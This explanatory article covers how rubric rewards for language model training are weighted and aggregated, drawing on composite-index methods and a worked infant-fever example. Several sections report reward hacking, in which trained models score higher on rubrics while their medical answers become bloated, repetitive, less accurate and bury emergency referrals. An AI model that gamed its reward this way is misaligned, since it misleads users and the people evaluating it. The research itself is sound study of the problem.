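# Weighting and gaming of composite rubric rewards in language model training

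## What a rubric reward is, and how it resembles a composite index

A rubric reward is a single number that scores a language model's answer against a list of written criteria. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Grading is easy when a program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on code. No comparable check exists for a medical question, an essay or a research summary, where an answer may be good in some respects and poor in others.

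A rubric handles such cases by splitting quality into separate criteria, each of which states one requirement and carries a weight. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer. A second language model, the judge (some papers say "verifier"), decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into the reward. Composite indices such as the Human Development Index and university league tables also combine several indicators into a single score, and the people who build them have spent decades working out what the weights do and how to test them.

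### From a question to a number

One invented example serves for all the worked calculations that follow. A parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever and asks what to do. At that age a fever can be the only visible sign of a serious infection, and the usual medical advice is to have a doctor examine the baby without delay. The invented rubric has five criteria:

| Criterion | The response... | Weight |
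|---|---|---|
| C1 | says to seek medical care now | 5 |
| C2 | lists warning signs | 2 |
| C3 | mentions fluids | 1 |
| C4 | explains how to take a temperature | 1 |
| C5 | reassures the parent | 1 |

Response A tells the parent to take the baby to a doctor now and nothing else, so it meets only C1. Response B lists warning signs, recommends fluids, explains the thermometer and reassures, but never says to see a doctor, so it meets C2 to C5. The weights add up to 10, so A scores 5/10 and B scores (2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/10, which are both 0.5. The reward does not separate them, even though a parent who follows A gets the baby examined and one who follows B may well stay at home. This happens because four lesser criteria can make up for a missing major one under a weighted sum, which is known in the field as compensation.

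Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the formula that has become standard. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, let *s<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the judge finds criterion *i* met and 0 if not, and let *w<sub>i</sub>* be its weight. The reward is the weighted sum of the verdicts divided by the total weight:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This works as long as every weight is positive. Many rubrics also contain criteria for things a response should avoid, with negative weights, so that meeting one of them costs points. The denominator then needs a small repair, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on the gaming of medical rubrics, writes as follows:

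$$R(x,y)=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so it equals the highest attainable score, and the clip raises any negative result to zero. If the denominator included negative weights, a score could exceed 1. For example, one rubric in the data that Gunjal and colleagues released is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis. Six criteria carry weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, and a seventh, for neglecting the danger of correcting too fast, carries −1. A faultless response earns 22 points, which gives 22/22, or 1, when divided by the sum of the positive weights, but 22/21 when divided by the sum of all the weights. In their own experiments with weighted sums, Gunjal and colleagues avoided this problem by phrasing such pitfalls positively ("the response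 avoids misinformation") and giving them a positive weight.

Clipping removes the penalty for errors in responses that would otherwise score below zero. A response to the acidosis question that meets no positive criterion and commits the error scores −1/22, which clipping raises to 0, the same score as an empty response. Clipping methods vary even for a single benchmark. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, assigns each criterion between −10 and +10 points. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official protocol lets a single conversation score below zero and clips only the average over all conversations, whereas the scoring procedure in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each response. Clipping each response gives a higher average whenever some responses fall below zero,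 so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

### From a number to a different model

A reward of 0.5 means little by itself. The method that most rubric training uses, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares it with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of *G* responses, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores all of them. Each response then receives an advantage, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, define as its distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation:

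$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Two devices keep the policy from moving too fast or too far. One limits how much credit a single update can give for changing a response's probability. The other, a KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting one. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Guo and colleagues used a β of 0.001, and some rubric training omits the penalty.

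Suppose the policy answers the parent four times. It produces A, B, a third response that meets all five criteria and scores 1.0, and a fourth that only mentions fluids and reassures the parent, which scores 0.2. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.29. The third response gets an advantage of +1.57 and the fourth gets −1.22. A and B get −0.17 each, so the update discourages them equally. If every response in the group had resembled either A or B, all rewards would have been 0.5, all advantages would have been zero, and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt.

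Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out a criterion's weight when no other criterion varies within the group. Suppose all 16 responses in a group meet C1, and one also mentions fluids. Fifteen score 0.5 and one scores 0.6, which gives that one an advantage of 3.87. In another group, all 16 meet C2 to C5, and one also meets C1 by saying to seek care now. Fifteen score 0.5 and one scores 1.0, but its advantage is again 3.87, even though C1 has five times the weight of the fluids criterion. Weights matter only when several criteria vary at once, which is one reason to distinguish a criterion's stated weight from its actual influence.

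The choice of denominator also makes no difference to GRPO in this form. Dividing by the sum of all the weights or only the positive ones gives the same advantages, provided both sums are positive, because multiplying all the rewards for one prompt by the same positive number does not change the advantages. Clipping does make a difference, since it can make unequal rewards equal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation favours questions whose answers receive similar rewards, and reports a proposal to drop this step. Without it, the size of the weights and the choice of denominator would affect the advantages.

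### Why developers use rubrics, and what *Rubrics as Rewards* found

Before rubrics, developers usually handled tasks without checkable answers by training a reward model, a network that learns from many human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Such models tend to pick up superficial features of the preferred answers, such as length and formatting, and their scores come without explanations. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, name interpretability and control among the main attractions of rubrics. A developer can see which criteria an answer met and can edit the rubric to change what is rewarded in training.

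Gunjal and colleagues tested the idea in medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each. Since experts had written few rubrics for such questions, language models wrote them from reference answers. Each question had seven or eight criteria on average. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO for 300 steps. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, which GPT-4o-mini judged.

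One way to combine a judge's verdicts is explicit aggregation, in which the judge rules on each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted sum of those verdicts. Another is implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "Essential" or "Optional" in place of numerical weights, and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version needs no hand-set weights, but nobody can calculate how much a given criterion contributed to the rating.

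Implicit aggregation did best overall. It improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, compared with a baseline in which the judge rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. These percentages are relative gains. Gunjal and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

Part of this improvement comes from the reference answers behind the rubrics. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, the baseline without a rubric scored 23.9%, and giving its judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers reached 32.0%, and rubrics that it wrote with them reached 35.9%. Using a rubric therefore added about eight points when no reference answer was available and about four when one was. Rubrics written by physicians reached 34.8%,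 no better than those the model wrote with reference answers. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question. In the main HealthBench experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning to please that particular judge. The multiple-choice result does not have this weakness.

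Developers have since applied the method well beyond medicine. *DR Tulu* (2025) used it to train agents that search the web and write long reports with citations, with a judge that can also award half marks. *RUBAS* (2026) uses it to make tool-using agents safer, and takes a weighted average twice, first to combine criteria into dimensions and then to combine dimensions into the reward. In *Autorubric* (2026), judging a 50-step run cost only about $12, and the average score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, though the best checkpoint was chosen on those same prompts. Rubrics can also be used to compare other rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B twice with identical settings, once on its own machine-written rubrics and once on those of the strongest rival method, then scored both models on criteria written by experts. The model trained on *Rubricon*'s rubrics scored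 higher at every checkpoint.

### The composite index and its ten steps

The standard manual for index builders is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It defines a composite indicator as the result of compiling individual indicators into a single index on the basis of an underlying model. Its running example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, including patents per head, internet access and mean years of schooling, into one score per country. If the analogy with a rubric reward holds, a criterion corresponds to an indicator, a response corresponds to a country, and the group of responses that GRPO compares corresponds to the league table.

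The OECD handbook lays out the work in ten steps. Most have a counterpart in a rubric reward:

| Step | What the index builder does | Counterpart in a rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Theoretical framework | defines the concept and its parts | Yes: deciding what makes an answer good |
| 2. Data selection | chooses relevant, sound indicators | Yes: writing the criteria |
| 3. Imputation of missing data | estimates values that some countries lack | Hardly any: the judge can rule on every criterion |
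| 4. Multivariate analysis | studies how the indicators move together | Yes: studying which verdicts go together |
| 5. Normalisation | puts the indicators on a common scale | In part: verdicts already run from 0 to 1, but some vary far more than others |
| 6. Weighting and aggregation | sets the weights and the combining rule | Yes: the weights and the weighted sum |
| 7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis | varies these choices and watches the ranks | Yes: varying the weights and watching which response wins |
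| 8. Back to the data | breaks the score down to see what drives it | Yes: reading the reward criterion by criterion |
| 9. Links to other indicators | compares the index with outside measures | Yes: checking the policy on held-out criteria, which play no part in training |
| 10. Visualisation | presents the results | None that affects training |

A later leaflet, the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, treats weighting and aggregation as separate steps and adds a check, once the index is built, for indicators that dominate the total or barely affect it.

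Work on rubrics has concentrated on the second step. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* observes that most of the literature is about writing better criteria, while the way of combining them has barely changed. Some of the neglected steps need adjusting before they can be applied to rubrics. The OECD handbook warns against multivariate analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators, and 16 responses judged on seven or eight criteria are probably such a sample. Pooling many prompts would help, but each prompt usually has its own rubric, whereas an index applies the same indicators to every country.

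The handbook also describes an old disagreement among statisticians about whether to combine indicators at all. Some would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators because they consider any weights arbitrary, while others think a single figure captures something real and gets attention. The handbook does not take sides, but it lists among the drawbacks of an index that it "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions", as happened with response B. Publishing the separate figures is a workable alternative for a country report, but a developer who trains with GRPO doesn't really have that option. The method needs a single advantage for each response, so someone has to choose the weights, even if they choose equal ones.

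### Where the analogy breaks down

Countries respond slowly to an index, if at all. A government that wanted to rank higher in the Technology Achievement Index could try to raise mean years of schooling, but the figure would take many years to move. Universities and hospitals react faster, and some try to improve their rank without improving their work, but they have other goals, and publishers update most rankings once a year. A language model trained on a rubric reward is optimized only for its score. In the main experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, each training run produced 153,600 scored responses (300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt), and every update moved the model towards whatever had scored well.

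Bad weights in an index therefore produce a misleading ranking of countries but barely change the countries themselves, whereas bad weights in training change the model being scored. *RubricCraft* (2026) says that once a rubric becomes a reward, "its defects become the policy's target". Guo and colleagues, who built the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, observed that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, so in the last stage of training they used rewards from preference models only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

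The clearest demonstration for rubrics so far comes from medicine and closely resembles the invented case. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained the small model Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical criteria and then graded it on HealthBench in two ways. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria for each conversation, the kind of rubric that training rewards. But it fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training had not used. These held-out criteria assess whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

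A language model graded the answers instead of clinicians, so the size of the fall on the held-out criteria is less certain than its direction. Two language model judges from different families also compared pairs of medical answers without a rubric, and they preferred the untrained model's answers in about 66% and 94% of cases, which supports the direction of the fall. The same judges preferred the trained model for creative writing and general dialogue, so training on a weighted sum does not always make answers worse.

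## Choosing the criteria

The first step in the OECD handbook, well before weighting, is to define what the index should measure and divide that concept into parts, since "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Builders should start from what is desirable to measure, whether or not the data already exist. The Technology Achievement Index, for instance, has four parts: creation of technology, diffusion of recent innovations, diffusion of old innovations, and human skills. The definition also determines what to leave out. For example, the handbook excludes research spending from an index of innovation performance because it is an input, unlike the number of new products, which is an output.

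Rubric authors face similar choices. In the acidosis rubric described earlier, a response earns 5 points for recommending a safe dose and 3 for showing the calculation. The 3 points make sense if the answer should teach the reader, but not if only the dose matters. Many rubrics also start from whatever material is available. When a language model writes criteria from a reference answer, as in the work of Gunjal and colleagues, the reference shows what a good answer contains but not how answers tend to go wrong.

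Choosing the criteria already weights the reward, even before anyone assigns numerical weights. A quality that no criterion covers has zero weight, and a topic gains weight with each criterion that covers it.

### Weight by omission and by number

Suppose two responses to the parent of the feverish baby both meet all five criteria, but one also recommends aspirin, which doctors advise against for young children because it can trigger a rare and dangerous illness. Both score 1.0 because the invented rubric has no criterion for safe use of medicines, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Changing the five existing weights would not make the scores differ.

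The effect of the number of criteria is easier to miss. Suppose the author replaces C2, "lists warning signs", with four criteria, one each for trouble breathing, poor feeding, a rash and unusual sleepiness, each with the old weight of 2. The total weight rises from 10 to 16. Warning signs now make up half of it instead of a fifth, and seeking care falls from a half to 5/16. Response A, which only tells the parent to see a doctor, drops from 0.5 to 0.31. Response B, which never mentions a doctor, rises from 0.5 to 0.69 if it lists all four signs. The two responses used to tie, but training would now favour B. Giving each new criterion a weight of 0.5 would have kept the old balance.

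The OECD handbook points out that if every variable has the same weight, the dimension with the most variables has the most influence. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives two small examples for rubrics. In one, a response that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In the other, a response outscores a more informative one because three overlapping criteria give it credit for the same recommendation.

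Index builders call such overlap double counting. If two indicators with weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> measure the same thing, that thing has a weight of *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>. A high correlation suggests double counting but doesn't prove it. In an index of e-business readiness, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but they may capture different aspects of adoption. The handbook therefore advises builders to consider what the indicators mean as well as the statistics.

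*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) offers two tests for redundant criteria. The first is whether two criteria give different information about a response or reward the same property twice. The second is whether removing a criterion changes what the rubric evaluates or only how it allocates points. A rubric can reasonably include a criterion that is a prerequisite for another. For example, it can check both that code compiles and that it passes its tests, because code that compiles may still fail them.

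Some common advice on writing criteria makes double counting more likely. Under the guidelines in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), each criterion should evaluate one thing, so an item requiring a response to say that George Washington was the first president and served two terms becomes two criteria. This makes each verdict clearer, but it doubles the total weight on these facts unless the rubric writer divides the original weight between the two criteria.

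*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has language models write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, then deletes exact duplicates but keeps near-duplicates, on the grounds that a point several roles raise independently may well be important. Such repetition is a reasonable sign of what matters, but keeping the near-duplicates is a poor way to set a weight, because the weight then depends on how many versions happen to survive. Merging them into one criterion with a higher weight would keep the information and make the choice of weight explicit.

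Repeating a requirement across criteria can also weaken a countermeasure to reward gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) drops criteria at random during training. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, a requirement that appears in three criteria disappears completely only one time in eight. The method therefore includes an option to group similar criteria and drop them together.

### Rubrics that reward contents more than they penalize faults

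The largest omission in current rubrics seems to be criteria for faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined both what rubrics contain and how models trained on them turn out. The study used 12,519 training prompts in medicine and 19,806 in science, with rubrics from a machine-written collection called RubricHub. The main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained with GRPO for five passes over the data, with 16 responses per prompt and a β of 0.01.

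To separate the judge's errors from flaws in the rubrics, they trained once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each field. They used a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) only for evaluation. The strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of verdicts.

A language model then sorted 12,956 criteria, from 500 prompts, by what each one checks. The table shows the results for the medical run with the strong judge:

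| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that should appear | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Correctness of what the response states | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Things that should not appear | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
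| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Presence criteria require a response to contain something, and absence criteria require it to avoid a fault. The remaining 1.1% of the weight is on criteria that fit neither group.

The panel also compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and the overall rating by 1.02. The safety rating fell by 0.15, even though the trained model met far more of the criteria for safety disclaimers. Answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

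The size of the decline varied. On HealthBench questions, the same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. In science, the model trained with the strong judge lost 0.31 points overall and still won 37.6% of its comparisons with the starting model.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between presence criteria and worse answers as correlational. For a given prompt, meeting more presence criteria over the course of training was correlated with longer answers (0.53) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not with a higher proportion of incorrect claims. This matters for the fall in correctness because the judges' scale counted errors, and an answer with five or more false claims was to get the lowest rating. An answer three times as long would tend to score lower even if its claims were just as reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure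 how much results vary between runs.

Judgments made without a rubric also depend heavily on the instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same instructions, then had some of their models judged under a different set. One model beat its starting model in 20.7% of comparisons under the first set and 88.6% under the second. The 78.4% figure therefore depends partly on the instructions.

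However, some of the deterioration would be hard to excuse under any instructions. After Ryu and colleagues trained the same starting model on RubricHub's medical rubrics, it answered a question about allergies and coughing, signed off with "Stay well!", and then answered the question again several times.

Ryu and colleagues also tested whether weighting faults more heavily would solve the problem. The model trained on the ordinary weighted sum won 3.1% of comparisons with the starting model. The win rate was 8.5% with higher weights on the absence criteria, and 4.3% with two added general criteria, one against unnecessary content and one against factual errors. Answers stayed above 8,000 characters in all three cases, compared with about 2,400 for the starting model.

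A reward that combined the rubric score with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct, raised the win rate to 68.0% and cut the average answer to 3,533 characters. Some of that gain is unsurprising, since the judges' instructions also emphasize necessity and correctness.

The general criteria may have done so little because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Almost any long answer from a small model contains something unnecessary or wrong, and if all 16 responses in a group fail a criterion, it has no effect on their advantages, whatever its weight. A measure that works sentence by sentence can still distinguish an answer with two superfluous sentences from one with twenty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the combining rule may also be partly responsible, based on an experiment that changed only how the criteria were combined.

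### Why optimization makes omissions worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimization reduces a quality that the criteria omit.

In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and the person's utility *U*(*s*) in state *s* rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a lower limit. The person gives a machine a proxy, a goal that rises with some of the attributes but ignores at least one, and the machine raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

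If this process settles in some state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower limit. If an omitted attribute were still above its limit, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would improve the proxy further, so the process would not have settled.

This outcome is tolerable if the lower limits are. A further theorem gives the condition under which it is not. For any level of utility *u*, consider the states that are both possible and at least that good:

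$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s)\ge u\}$$

Suppose this set is compact for every *u*, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee fails without compactness. Given some technical conditions, the set is compact if attributes have diminishing returns, so that each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses.

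Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. For simplicity, suppose none can be negative. Utility is then highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement is highest when those two are about 7.1 each and the others are 0. Moving from the first state to the second raises the proxy from 10 to about 14.1 and lowers utility from 20 to about 14.1.

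Completeness also conflicts with conciseness. Every extra sentence might meet another criterion, but it lengthens the answer and may introduce an error. The theorem does not carry over exactly. Verdicts are yes or no, so a policy that met every criterion would gain nothing by sacrificing other qualities. The medical policy of Mahmoud and colleagues was far from that point, since it met criteria worth only about 43% of the weight at the end of training. The theorem also concerns optimization taken to its limit, whereas real training stops early and a KL penalty restrains it. Some qualities may improve together, as when a model learns more accurate medicine. The theorem makes harm to omitted qualities unsurprising, but it cannot predict its size.

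Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values, which is hard when nobody has listed them. The other is to keep updating the proxy so that it includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Even if the machine wastes no resources, each update guarantees improvement only close to the current state, after which the person has to choose again. For example, the starting model of Mahmoud and colleagues scored 5.71 out of 7 for conciseness, so a rubric author who had read its answers would have had little reason to add a criterion for it, but the score had fallen to 2.80 by the end of training.

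### Why faults are harder to list than contents

A rubric author can use a good answer to make a finite list of required contents. But as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, an answer can be misleading, bloated, tangential, overconfident or subtly false in too many ways to list. Which of these faults matter also depends on the policy, which changes during training.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on rubrics without pitfalls, which had made up 13% to 15% of the criteria in their two datasets. It scored 37.2% on HealthBench, the same as when they included pitfalls. They suggest this is because writing a useful pitfall requires anticipating the policy's most common or most serious failures, which language models do poorly. HealthBench may also have been insensitive to the change, since presence criteria make up 76.1% of its weight too, by Mahmoud and colleagues' count.

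Observed failures are a better source of criteria than imagination. *MASRubric* (2026) runs a system of cooperating AI agents on questions with known answers, collects the runs that end in a wrong answer and has a model write criteria from them. *RubricCraft* compares attempts by different models under different settings and reports any difference that no criterion covers. The attempts need to vary in quality, because a set of similar quality reveals little, whether it is strong or weak. Both methods can find only the faults that occur in the attempts they examine, so a developer would need to repeat them with fresh answers as training changes the policy.

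### Checking the balance of a rubric

A developer can check for hidden weights before training. The first step is to write down the parts of a good response and the share of the weight each should have, preferably before reading the criteria. The next is to tag every criterion with the part it checks, and to note whether a response meets it by including something or by avoiding a fault. The developer then adds up the weights for each tag, ignoring any minus signs, and divides by the total. For the invented rubric, the result might look like this:

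| What the criteria check | Criteria | Intended share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the baby to a doctor | C1 | 50% | 50% |
| Warning signs | C2 | 15% | 20% |
| Care at home | C3, C4 | 10% | 20% |
| Reassurance | C5 | 5% | 10% |
| No false or dangerous advice | none | 20% | 0% |

Care at home and reassurance have twice their intended share of the total weight, and all five criteria reward a response for including something. A sixth criterion with a weight of 2.5 would give safe advice its intended 20% but would also cut the share for seeing a doctor from 50% to 40%. Resetting all the weights from the intended shares is better, with each tag's share divided among the criteria that have that tag. C3 and C4 would then get 5% each.

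With thousands of prompts, a language model can do the tagging while a person checks a sample. The totals are worth calculating for each prompt as well as on average, because the average can look reasonable even when many rubrics have no absence criteria. Finally, the developer should try any new criterion on a group of the policy's responses. If they all fail it, as probably happened with the general criteria of Ryu and colleagues, a larger weight will not help, and the developer needs a narrower criterion or a graded measure.

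## Setting the weights

In a weighted sum, the weight of 5 on C1 in the invented rubric determines how much credit from other criteria makes up for failing C1. The rubric's author probably means that telling the parent to seek care is five times as important as mentioning fluids, but that doesn't describe how the weight affects the reward.

To see the difference, let the weight of C1 vary while the other four weights stay at 2, 1, 1 and 1. Response A only sends the parent to a doctor, and response B does everything else:

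| Weight of C1 | Score of A | Score of B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.56 | B |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |

Weights of 4, 5 and 6 for C1 are hard to tell apart as judgments of importance, but the choice among them can reverse which of two responses scores higher. The other four criteria are worth 5 together, so at a weight of 6, every response that meets C1 outscores every response that fails it. At 4, a policy can earn more by leaving out the doctor and covering everything else than by meeting C1 alone.

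The OECD handbook points out that builders usually intend weights to express importance, but weights do so only under combining rules that don't let a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. A weighted sum also assumes that the trade-off rate between two criteria never depends on the others. In the invented rubric, reassurance (C5) is worth half as much as a list of warning signs whether or not the response mentions a doctor. But reassurance may help a parent who is on the way to a doctor and harm one who has decided to stay at home, so no single weight for it suits both cases.

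### The price of a year of life

The best-known dispute about exchange rates concerns the Human Development Index, which gives equal weight to life expectancy, schooling and income. In 2010 its publisher, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), switched from an ordinary average of the three to a geometric mean. The economist Martin Ravallion then asked how much extra income per person would keep a country's index unchanged if its life expectancy fell by one year.

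The answer follows from the formula. The life expectancy part is proportional to *L* − *L*<sub>0</sub> and the income part to ln(*Y*/*Y*<sub>0</sub>), where *L*<sub>0</sub> and *Y*<sub>0</sub> are the levels that count as zero. For a small change, the income that compensates for each year lost is

$$-\frac{dY}{dL}=\frac{Y\,\ln(Y/Y_0)}{L-L_0}$$

When income is close to *Y*<sub>0</sub>, the logarithm is close to zero, and so is the price of a year of life. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) put that price at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The richest country's income was 460 times Zimbabwe's, but its price for a year of life was more than 17,000 times as high. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by $0.52 per person and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's score on the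 index. By contrast, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) found that the index valued an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return.

Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, rejected this reading. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, he argued that the index measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead lives they value, rather than welfare. Extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities in a rich country, so it takes a great deal of income there to add as much as a year of life does. On this view, the ratios describe what income and health contribute to capabilities, not the monetary value of life.

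Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that the UNDP had changed the formula because the old one let the three parts substitute for each other too freely. That reason is itself a complaint about the exchange rates between the parts. In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011), Ravallion also asked where the theory of capabilities gives guidance on how to value life against income.

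Fleurbaey (2018) later defended the exchange rates in *On Human Development Indicators*, arguing that people would rather live an extra year in good conditions than in poor ones, so it is reasonable for the year to add less to a poor country's index. This does not mean that saving lives there matters less, because a separate judgement about the world as a whole can give priority to the worst off. Fleurbaey concedes that the UNDP publishes no such judgement, which makes the index easy to misread in this way.

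*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Ravallion's preferred alternative, an index developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty, has more sensible exchange rates between its components than the Human Development Index but produces less sensible rankings. The choice of formula may also matter little to countries in practice, since *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* reports that the rival formulas rank them in much the same way.

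Neither defence helps someone designing a rubric reward, because training acts on the exchange rates directly. It is also little reassurance that most rankings barely change, since training can move the policy towards exactly those responses where the exchange raises the reward.

### Asking people

Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues (2019) note in *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* that decades of work on indices have produced no agreed best method for setting weights. Most indices use equal weights, which set every exchange rate at one to one. In the invented rubric, equal weights would give A a score of 0.2 and B 0.8.

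The simplest alternative is to give each of several experts 100 points to divide among the indicators, then average the results. This is quick and transparent, but the OECD handbook warns that experts become inconsistent with more than about ten indicators. They may also favor whatever seems urgent, for example by giving ozone pollution extra weight only because they think a government has neglected it. The equivalent mistake in a rubric would be to put a high weight on whatever the current model does badly and keep that weight after the model has improved.

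In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, experts compare two indicators at a time and say how many times more important one is, on a scale from 1 to 9. The weights are the numbers whose ratios best fit the answers. Eight indicators require 28 comparisons, although seven would be enough to fix the weights. The extra answers make the result less sensitive to any single mistake and reveal contradictions, such as ranking patents above exports, exports above schooling and schooling above patents. When the handbook applied this method to the Technology Achievement Index, technology exports and university enrolment each received more than 20% of the weight, and South Korea rose from fifth place under equal weights to second.

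Both methods ask about importance and then use the answers as exchange rates. Conjoint analysis, which comes from market research, avoids this by asking people to choose between whole alternatives and working out the rates from their choices. Applied to the invented rubric, it would mean showing a physician responses A and B without any weights. If the physician prefers A, then

$$w_1 > w_2+w_3+w_4+w_5$$

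Each further choice adds another inequality of this kind, in which the criteria that only the preferred response meets must outweigh those that only the other response meets. A drawback is that the method requires many choices, and these depend on who makes them and how the alternatives are worded. There may also be no weights that satisfy every inequality if the value of one criterion depends on whether another is met.

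### Asking a model, or learning from outcomes

A training set with thousands of rubrics has too many weights for experts to set by hand, so a language model usually writes them along with the criteria. Yang and colleagues tested how well this works on six benchmarks, changing only the weights and keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. Each benchmark item has a prompt and two responses, one labelled as better, and accuracy is the share of items in which the better response gets the higher score.

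When GPT-4.1 assigned numerical weights to all the criteria at once, accuracy changed by −0.9 to +0.8 percentage points compared with equal weights. Coarse importance levels like those Gunjal and colleagues used ("Essential", "Optional") raised it by 0.1 to 2.6 points. Models seem able to separate major criteria from minor ones, but their finer distinctions do little to improve accuracy.

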